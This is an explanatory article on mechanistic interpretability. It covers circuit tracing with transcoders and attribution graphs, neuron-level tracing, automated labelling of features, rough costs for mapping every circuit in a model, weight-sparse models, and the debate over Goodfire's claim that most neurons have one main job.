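The coloured-objects result shows how much work sharing could save. The two circuits have 29 and 28 heads, but they overlap so much that researchers have only 32 different heads to explain instead of 57. If every further task also used 28 heads and only three of them were new, a hundred tasks would involve 326 different heads, compared with about 2,800 if each circuit's heads were counted separately. Those 326 would be most of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads. This estimate is optimistic, since some tasks share almost no heads with IOI and a shared head may do a different job in each task.

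Interactions grow much faster. A set of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten times as many parts means about a hundred times as many pairs:

| Parts | Number | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the IOI circuit | 26 | 325 |
| Heads in GPT-2 medium | 384 | 73,536 |
| Heads in Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 523,776 |
| MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | about 105 billion |

Three parts can also have a joint effect that no pair of them has, and Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads form about 178 million groups of three. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a full analysis of interactions among all of a model's units is intractable. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) therefore measures only pairs of heads, in models such as Gemma 3 4B.

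Most pairs probably matter little. McGrath and colleagues found that removing an attention layer usually left most later attention layers almost unchanged. But researchers can't tell which pairs matter by testing heads one at a time. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures all 45 pairs among ten heads from the IOI circuit. It separates synergy, an effect that two heads have only together, from redundancy, where either head can replace the other. Synergy was strongest between induction and S-inhibition heads, and redundancy was strongest between duplicate token and induction heads. Both results fit Wang and colleagues' account of how these heads connect. Three heads, including the name movers 9.9 and 10.0, had almost no effect when the researchers patched them individually but mattered in pairs.

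The understanding that accumulates from one circuit to the next is therefore mainly knowledge of parts. Each explained head or algorithm can make the next circuit easier to explain, in the same model and sometimes in another. Predicting what the model will do also requires knowing how circuits combine on a particular prompt. For example, complete accounts of factual recall and of copying wouldn't be enough to predict whether the model answers "Paris" or "Rome".

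## Tracing circuits in models with billions of parameters

Researchers began looking for circuits in much larger models soon after the IOI work. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Patching and other standard tools still worked at that size, and the researchers identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the letter. Some heads seemed to represent an answer by its place in the list, such as "second item", but this only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers labelled the answers with random letters.

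A year later, Bhaskar and colleagues applied edge pruning to CodeLlama 13B, a Meta model for writing code. Edge pruning attaches an adjustable gate to every connection, or edge, and learns which gates to close. The circuits they found for evaluating logical expressions kept less than 0.04 per cent of the model's edges and performed about as well as the whole model. That is still about 1,500 edges, and the search doesn't show what any of them carries.

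### How circuit tracing works

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses features as nodes instead of whole heads and layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. The steps are:

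1. Train a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it takes in what an MLP layer reads and predicts what the layer will output, with features as the intermediate step.
2. Build a replacement model by swapping the MLP layers for the transcoder. The attention layers stay as they are.
3. Fit the replacement model to one prompt. Run the original model on the prompt, then freeze the attention patterns and the layer norm factors at the values from that run. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, add an error node that supplies the difference.
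4. Compute the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features by reading examples of text that activate them, and group features with similar roles into supernodes.
7. Test the account by changing the activations of supernodes in the original model.

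Anthropic's transcoders work across layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where W(ℓ) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all the features so far, using further learned matrices D:

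ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training brings ŷ(ℓ) close to the real output and penalises active features, so that few are active at once. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

Cross-layer features shorten the paths in the graphs. In a small research model with 18 layers, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But they may also collapse a chain of steps in the real model into a single step in the graph.

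Freezing attention and layer norm makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate, because the features' thresholds are the only nonlinear part left. The edge from a feature s to a feature t is

A(s→t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output through all possible paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² contains the two-step influences, A³ the three-step ones, and so on, which gives a total of

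B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning by this ranking typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 of the edges. How far to prune is a matter of judgement. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give the number of nodes at four settings, with a score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph still accounts for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Input accounted for |
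|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 83% |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 58% |

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could work out the state first and then the capital. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin". Direct connections also run from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

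The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it against the original. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, a stronger intervention than ablation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model output something other than a capital.

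In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's. They first traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph that ran through California to Sacramento. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the model must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention.

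### Other mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some of the graphs revealed computation that Lindsey and colleagues hadn't expected. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The features affected the ending only when the researchers changed them at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder had missed the plan.

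For the sum 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit from 6 and 9 while others estimate the size of the answer. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, Haiku answered 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts from 6 + 6, so the account is incomplete. Haiku also uses its addition features in texts that require a sum without stating one, which is another case of a part that serves several tasks.

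The graphs support Nanda's guess that many routine circuits run on any prompt. On addition problems, a large share of the active features indicated only that the text was about numbers or that the next token should be a number. Lindsey and colleagues call these circuits "boring" and mostly leave them out of their diagrams, although the model needs them. Almost every prompt also activated several mechanisms in parallel, some of which competed.

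### How much the graphs leave out

A replacement model is useful only if it resembles the original. The best one for the 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a demanding set of prompts, which the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The transcoder for Haiku was less accurate, with a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

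After the researchers freeze attention and add error nodes, the replacement model matches the original exactly on a given prompt. The method guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by ablating features. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect measured in the original model. A change had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the effects diverged increasingly over later layers.

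Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Nobody can interpret error nodes or trace what influenced them. When a user disguised a harmful request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out how Haiku recognised the request.

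Frozen attention is a more basic problem, because the graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the model attends there. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the crucial step, in which the model attends to that token because it followed "Aunt" last time. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question showed that Haiku answered B because of features on the correct option, but not how it had identified that option.

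For the same reason, an attribution graph would leave out most of what the IOI circuit explains, although it would cover the MLPs, which that circuit omits. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the graphs to attention by tracing which pairs of features make a head attend to a token.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the features are often too specific to show what prompts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. To show that the 12 completions share a mechanism, a researcher has to group different features by hand each time. The transcoder contains connections that stay the same for every prompt, but these have proved hard to interpret.

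A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes, but working out the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, and validation can take longer. Lindsey and colleagues consider this fast compared with starting a research project from scratch, as Wang and colleagues had to. But they also say that their most consistent finding was the complexity behind even simple responses, and that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the mechanisms faithfully. The diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin therefore simplifies a pruned graph of an approximate model.

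### Tracing neurons without a transcoder

Researchers have to train a transcoder before they can trace anything. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip, for Google's Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. At an assumed three dollars an hour, it would cost about $630 for the smaller model and $11,500 for the larger. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that produces graphs from open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), but each new model still needs a transcoder.

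In January 2026, researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, and Stanford proposed tracing circuits directly through a model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons understated how well neurons work as the units of a circuit. Many of these comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. A better scoring method, RelP, closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the method it replaced. On a task that requires a verb to agree with its subject, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness.

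The researchers then repeated the Dallas example. An automatic search found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six kinds of group that Lindsey and colleagues had described, and changing five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

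This is good evidence that the two-step route isn't an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder, since it appears in a different model with different nodes. It is weaker evidence that neurons are easy to read, because the researchers knew which groups to look for and set aside more than nine-tenths of the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much less interpretable than transcoder features, though they tested only neurons above an activation threshold and didn't test the approach used here.

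Neuron tracing needs no extra training and has no error nodes, because neurons are parts of the original model. It still treats attention patterns as fixed. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so the neurons still need to be grouped and labelled.

### Faster search

Searching for a circuit also takes a lot of computation when the nodes are features, because there are so many possible connections between them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that edge pruning has to learn one parameter for each possible connection. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

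Yin and colleagues' alternative, CircuitLasso, records the model's activations on many inputs without intervening in it, then uses sparse linear regression to predict each component from earlier ones. The regression penalises every connection, so only the strongest remain. They tested it on 17 small transformers with known circuits, including one for IOI. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per circuit on average, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG, a leading method based on interventions. Its circuits had an average of 3.2 wrong edges, compared with 3.0 for EAP-IG.

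CircuitLasso saved more time on a practical task with Gemma 2 9B, which was to find features that made a classifier rely on gender when predicting someone's profession. It took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for an older method. Neither figure includes the time the researchers spent reading the selected features to decide which ones were about gender. The test also used features from a single layer, and the only full feature circuit the researchers traced was in GPT-2 small.

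That circuit shows why someone still has to check the results. It connects a feature for "hunger/thirst" to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues regard this connection as a spurious correlation, which probably arises because the two often occur in the same sentences. Regression finds features that vary together, but only an intervention can show whether one affects the other.

### Automatic labels

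Anthropic's researchers had tried to group features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Several later projects took up the problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by fixed rules. It measures how each feature responds to a set of related prompts, assigns the feature one of four roles, and merges features that share a role and a name. The rules worked in four areas of factual recall.

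In April 2026, the Transluce and Stanford team automated the whole process, from tracing to labeling. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes a profile of each neuron that records how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. An algorithm groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and a second tries to predict the group's profile from the description alone. Descriptions that lead to better predictions get higher scores.

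The researchers compared the language model's descriptions with an expert's for eight groups from the Dallas circuit. Descriptions of what activates a group had almost equal average scores (0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert). For how the group affects the answer, the language model scored higher (0.81 against 0.65). Its descriptions were each the best of 20 attempts, which may explain part of its lead.

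Running the process on the capitals questions produced 64 groups, a number the researchers chose by hand. Switching off the group that the system labelled "capital city first token" made Llama answer "Texas" instead of "Austin". Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off individually. The labelling took no human time, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the circuit and which groups matter.

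In the simplest and cheapest version, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B and then sort the descriptions into supernodes (*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*). This cost 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one with about 585. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made that answer more likely.

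Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with human-made ones from 15 graphs. When a language model had to pick out text that activates a given supernode, it did equally well with both kinds (about 82 per cent). When it had to pick out a member feature by its description, it scored 81 per cent with the automatic supernodes and 67 per cent with the human-made ones, for groups of similar size. The second test favours the automatic method because that method forms groups from those same descriptions. A person may have good reason to group features that have different descriptions but do the same job in the graph.

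GPT-5 mini is not given the graph's connections, or the layer and token position of each feature. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the mechanism, which researchers already know in some detail. A human reader could use the connections, but Anthropic's researchers also mislabelled addition features when they relied on text examples alone.

The low price lets researchers explore without a hypothesis. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model choose the 10 most interesting for people to review. Two of the 10 seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

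### What it would cost to cover a model

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to trace every circuit in a model. Suppose that a graph takes a researcher 1.5 hours and that a working year has 2,000 hours. If a quarter of prompts give a satisfying account, and failures take as long as successes, each circuit requires four graphs on average, or six hours of work.

For the automated version, suppose that labelling costs 61 cents a graph and that a researcher spends 1.5 hours on one graph in every 100, the proportion that Patel and colleagues reviewed. The numbers of circuits below are the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, together with one million as the low end of Amodei's "millions":

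| Assumed circuits | Graphs | All by hand | Automatic labels | Review of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 6,400 | 5 person-years | $3,900 | 2.4 weeks |
| 400,000 | 1.6 million | 1,200 person-years | $1 million | 12 person-years |
| 1 million | 4 million | 3,000 person-years | $2.4 million | 30 person-years |
| 240 million | 960 million | 720,000 person-years | $590 million | 7,200 person-years |
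| 4 billion | 16 billion | 12 million person-years | $9.8 billion | 120,000 person-years |

Tracing circuits by hand is feasible only if a model has very few of them. With automatic labels, a large AI company could afford a million circuits. But the two columns don't cover the same work. The price of automatic labelling covers only the labels, not computing the graphs or running experiments to validate them, and it is based on a model with two billion parameters. Labelling also can't help with the three-quarters of prompts on which tracing fails because of error nodes or missing attention. If 99 per cent of the graphs go unreviewed, most of the mistakes in them will go unnoticed.

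The estimate also depends on other assumptions. It could be too high, because one graph often contains several circuits and familiar parts should make later graphs quicker to read. But it could be too low, because one prompt rarely shows how far a mechanism extends, and a single circuit may therefore need many successful graphs.

The table also depends on the assumption that researchers know which prompts to trace. In Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills, with the exponent of 0.08 used earlier, only about one prediction in 40 million depends on the millionth most common skill. Someone who traced random text would need about 40 million graphs to come across that skill once, which would take 30,000 person-years by hand or cost $24 million in automatic labels. A researcher could find it immediately with a well-chosen prompt, but only if someone already suspected that the skill existed.

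## Attempts to describe every unit of a model

Tracing one prompt at a time finds only the circuits that someone thought to look for. Researchers could avoid this by describing every part of a model once, in terms that hold on every input, and then using that description to identify the circuits. Nobody has such a description of a large model. OpenAI has tried training models with very few connections, Anthropic has worked through all the connections of a tiny model, and a startup called Goodfire has begun labelling the neurons of ordinary large models.

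### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every MLP neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream, so nobody can follow its connections one by one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many dimensions.

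The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The nodes in these circuits are much finer than those in the IOI circuit. A node might be one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

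One circuit closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key, so the end of the string attends back to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies the kind of mark that opened the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

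Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. But the average falls as the text gets longer. In 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did. A stray bracket in a comment above the list caused the opposite mistake.

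These circuits are among the most fully explained in any language model, but each explanation covers only a chosen task. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. Some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text and others didn't. The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. They hope that with so few connections, people will eventually be able to read circuits directly from the weights without choosing a task first.

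With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser models had smaller, more readable circuits but predicted code less well. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but most of the entries in its matrices are then zero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs matrices with 10 billion entries, more than Llama 3.1 8B has. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still unsolved.

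A readable model also doesn't explain the models already in use, which may do the same tasks in other ways. To address this, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the pair so that a computation could switch between models partway through and still give the ordinary model's answer. They describe the results as preliminary.

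### Reading the weights of a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Anthropic's researchers tried to interpret an existing set of weights. Their model has a single layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder whose 4,096 features were meant to be easier to interpret than neurons.

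These parts don't connect to each other directly. One part writes a vector to the residual stream, and a later part reads the stream along a vector of its own. The strength of the connection between them, the virtual weight, is the dot product of the two:

virtual weight from i to j = (vector that i writes) · (vector that j reads)

A virtual weight is the same on every prompt, so a complete list of them would describe the model independently of any particular prompt, which attribution graphs can't do. The list would also cover attention, because one group of virtual weights determines which tokens attend to which.

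The vectors have too few dimensions for each virtual weight to be set separately. The 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 possible outputs form 16.8 million pairs, but at most about 2.1 million parameters determine all of these virtual weights. When training strengthens a useful connection, it therefore changes others too, some of them by a large amount. The researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

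For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the answer is "IN", and its largest virtual weight to the output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse.

To find such weights, the researchers measured two properties. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If a lists the amounts that a weight adds to each output token's score, and p lists the tokens' probabilities, then

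effectiveness = ½ × average over the data of Var_p(a)

where Var_p is the variance weighted by those probabilities. If a weight changes only one token's score, by an amount a, and that token has probability q, the variance is a² × q × (1 − q). Suppose that one weight adds 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001, and another adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3. Their effectiveness is 0.000045 and 0.105, so the smaller weight is about 2,300 times as effective. This is how a large weight towards "utions" can make almost no difference, since other parts of the model have already made that token very unlikely.

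A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Helpfulness answers the question more directly, but it takes far more computation to measure, because one weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

A weight's size was a poor guide to how effective it was or whether it was helpful. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is a more common continuation. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but some were harmful. For a feature that responds to French word endings, the largest raw weights pointed to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness removed those but left some harmful weights near the top.

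Many of the virtual weights turned out to be unnecessary:

| Least effective weights removed | Rise in loss | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 331 million |
| 70% | 0.01 nats | about 99 million |
| 85% | 0.1 nats | about 50 million |

Loss here is measured in nats. A rise of 0.01 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent on average, and a rise of 0.1 lowers it by about 10 per cent.

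Even the shortest of these complete lists of the tiny model's connections has 17 times as many entries as the original model has parameters. The researchers also found more helpful virtual weights than parameters, so unhelpful weights that the pruning missed can't fully explain the length. They suspect that a better choice of features would give a shorter list.

### Neurons with one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He had helped persuade them to give up. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the neuron for cats and cars famous, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from it. By the project's most generous measure, this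 worked for about 1.7 per cent of the neurons. In the same year, an Anthropic rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape shared by a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. A revision of 30 October, reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape links them.

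He also retrained InceptionV1, the image network from *Zoom In*, keeping its size and training data but adding later improvements to its architecture. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but didn't combine unrelated things.

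He attributes most neurons with several meanings to what he calls recursive generalization, rather than to superposition. During training, a neuron adds new meanings related to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

His best-known figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and they count neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. In recent models such as Qwen3, the activation is a product of two numbers that the neuron reads from the residual stream:

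activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is active, and the other number, called up, can make its activation positive or negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects. Different inputs may cause each.

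In a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimated that

- about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
- about 7 per cent have two related jobs,
- and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If the audit is representative, the last group alone contains roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

The 90 per cent isn't comparable with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. The older figure measures how well explanations predicted activations, whereas the new one depends on judging whether a pole's activations belong together. The models also differ, and a neuron with a different meaning at each pole now counts as two clean poles. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 2023 figure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata reckons that about 70 per cent of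 a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. Since the model hadn't changed, the increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different standard, though nobody has measured how much comes from each.

### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, came out on 10 November. Cammarata is a co-author. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many separate groups of MLP neurons, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one shared expert processes every token.

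They first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the most active neurons in the chosen experts, 320 out of 4,096 in each layer, and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. This helps the case for neurons, because weak activations are the hardest to explain, and a researcher who ignores them misses little of what the model does on average. But the average loss could hide damage to skills that the model seldom uses.

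To see what each neuron does in its circuits, the researchers next traced which earlier parts of the model activate it and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

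Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers then measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron this could undo. It recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be restored.
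- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and got stronger activations than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests avoid most of the argument about what counts as one job, because they check only whether a description predicts the neuron's behaviour. The first test is the easiest to pass. Someone who knows only that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a random one, but will still miss the passages about tornadoes. The 95 per cent accuracy would also be less useful in a search through ordinary text, where any one neuron is seldom active. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of passages, whether or not the neuron fires in them. In 1,000 passages, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms and find, at most, the one real case.

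The simulation test is harder to pass, because a simulated activation at the wrong time or strength leaves some of the damage in place. But the test covers only strong activations and simulates one neuron while the rest of the model computes as usual.

### What counts as one meaning

One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one.

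Cammarata agrees that the percentage depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes, and on choices such as whether to count two similar idioms in different languages as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. When Cammarata looked closely at the strong activations in some small samples, about 97 per cent of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying on any single score, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

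He thinks it matters more why two meanings share a neuron. In one large model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr" in them, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". An auditor who stopped after the first look would have wrongly called this neuron polysemantic. His audit tool made similar mistakes. Because it looked only at the preceding text, it marked a neuron for the Titanic as having unrelated functions, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

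Nanda's objection still has force, because a link that is clear in hindsight may not help predict what else a neuron will fire on. Nobody who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would expect it to fire on "do it yourself". Recursive generalization may explain how the neuron acquired both meanings, but a description of it still has to mention both. With enough patience, an auditor can find some connection between almost any two things. A good check would be to count how often the same auditors find connections in artificial neurons made by mixing real ones at random.

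### Tests by other researchers

By late November 2026, nobody outside Goodfire appeared to have replicated the 90 per cent figure. The findings hadn't been peer reviewed, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Goodfire, which was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability.

The claim about sparsity has had an outside test. On the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose:

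| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

All of these shares are much higher than Goodfire's 7.8 per cent, partly because Goodfire left the shared expert running but didn't include it in the total. inneratom-ai found that the same procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together instead reduced the share needed to 12 per cent.

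Neurons inside experts may also look more selective than they are. A router tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, so each neuron there processes only a narrow range of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. The effect may be weaker in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, but nobody had yet tested this. A labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim was still to come.

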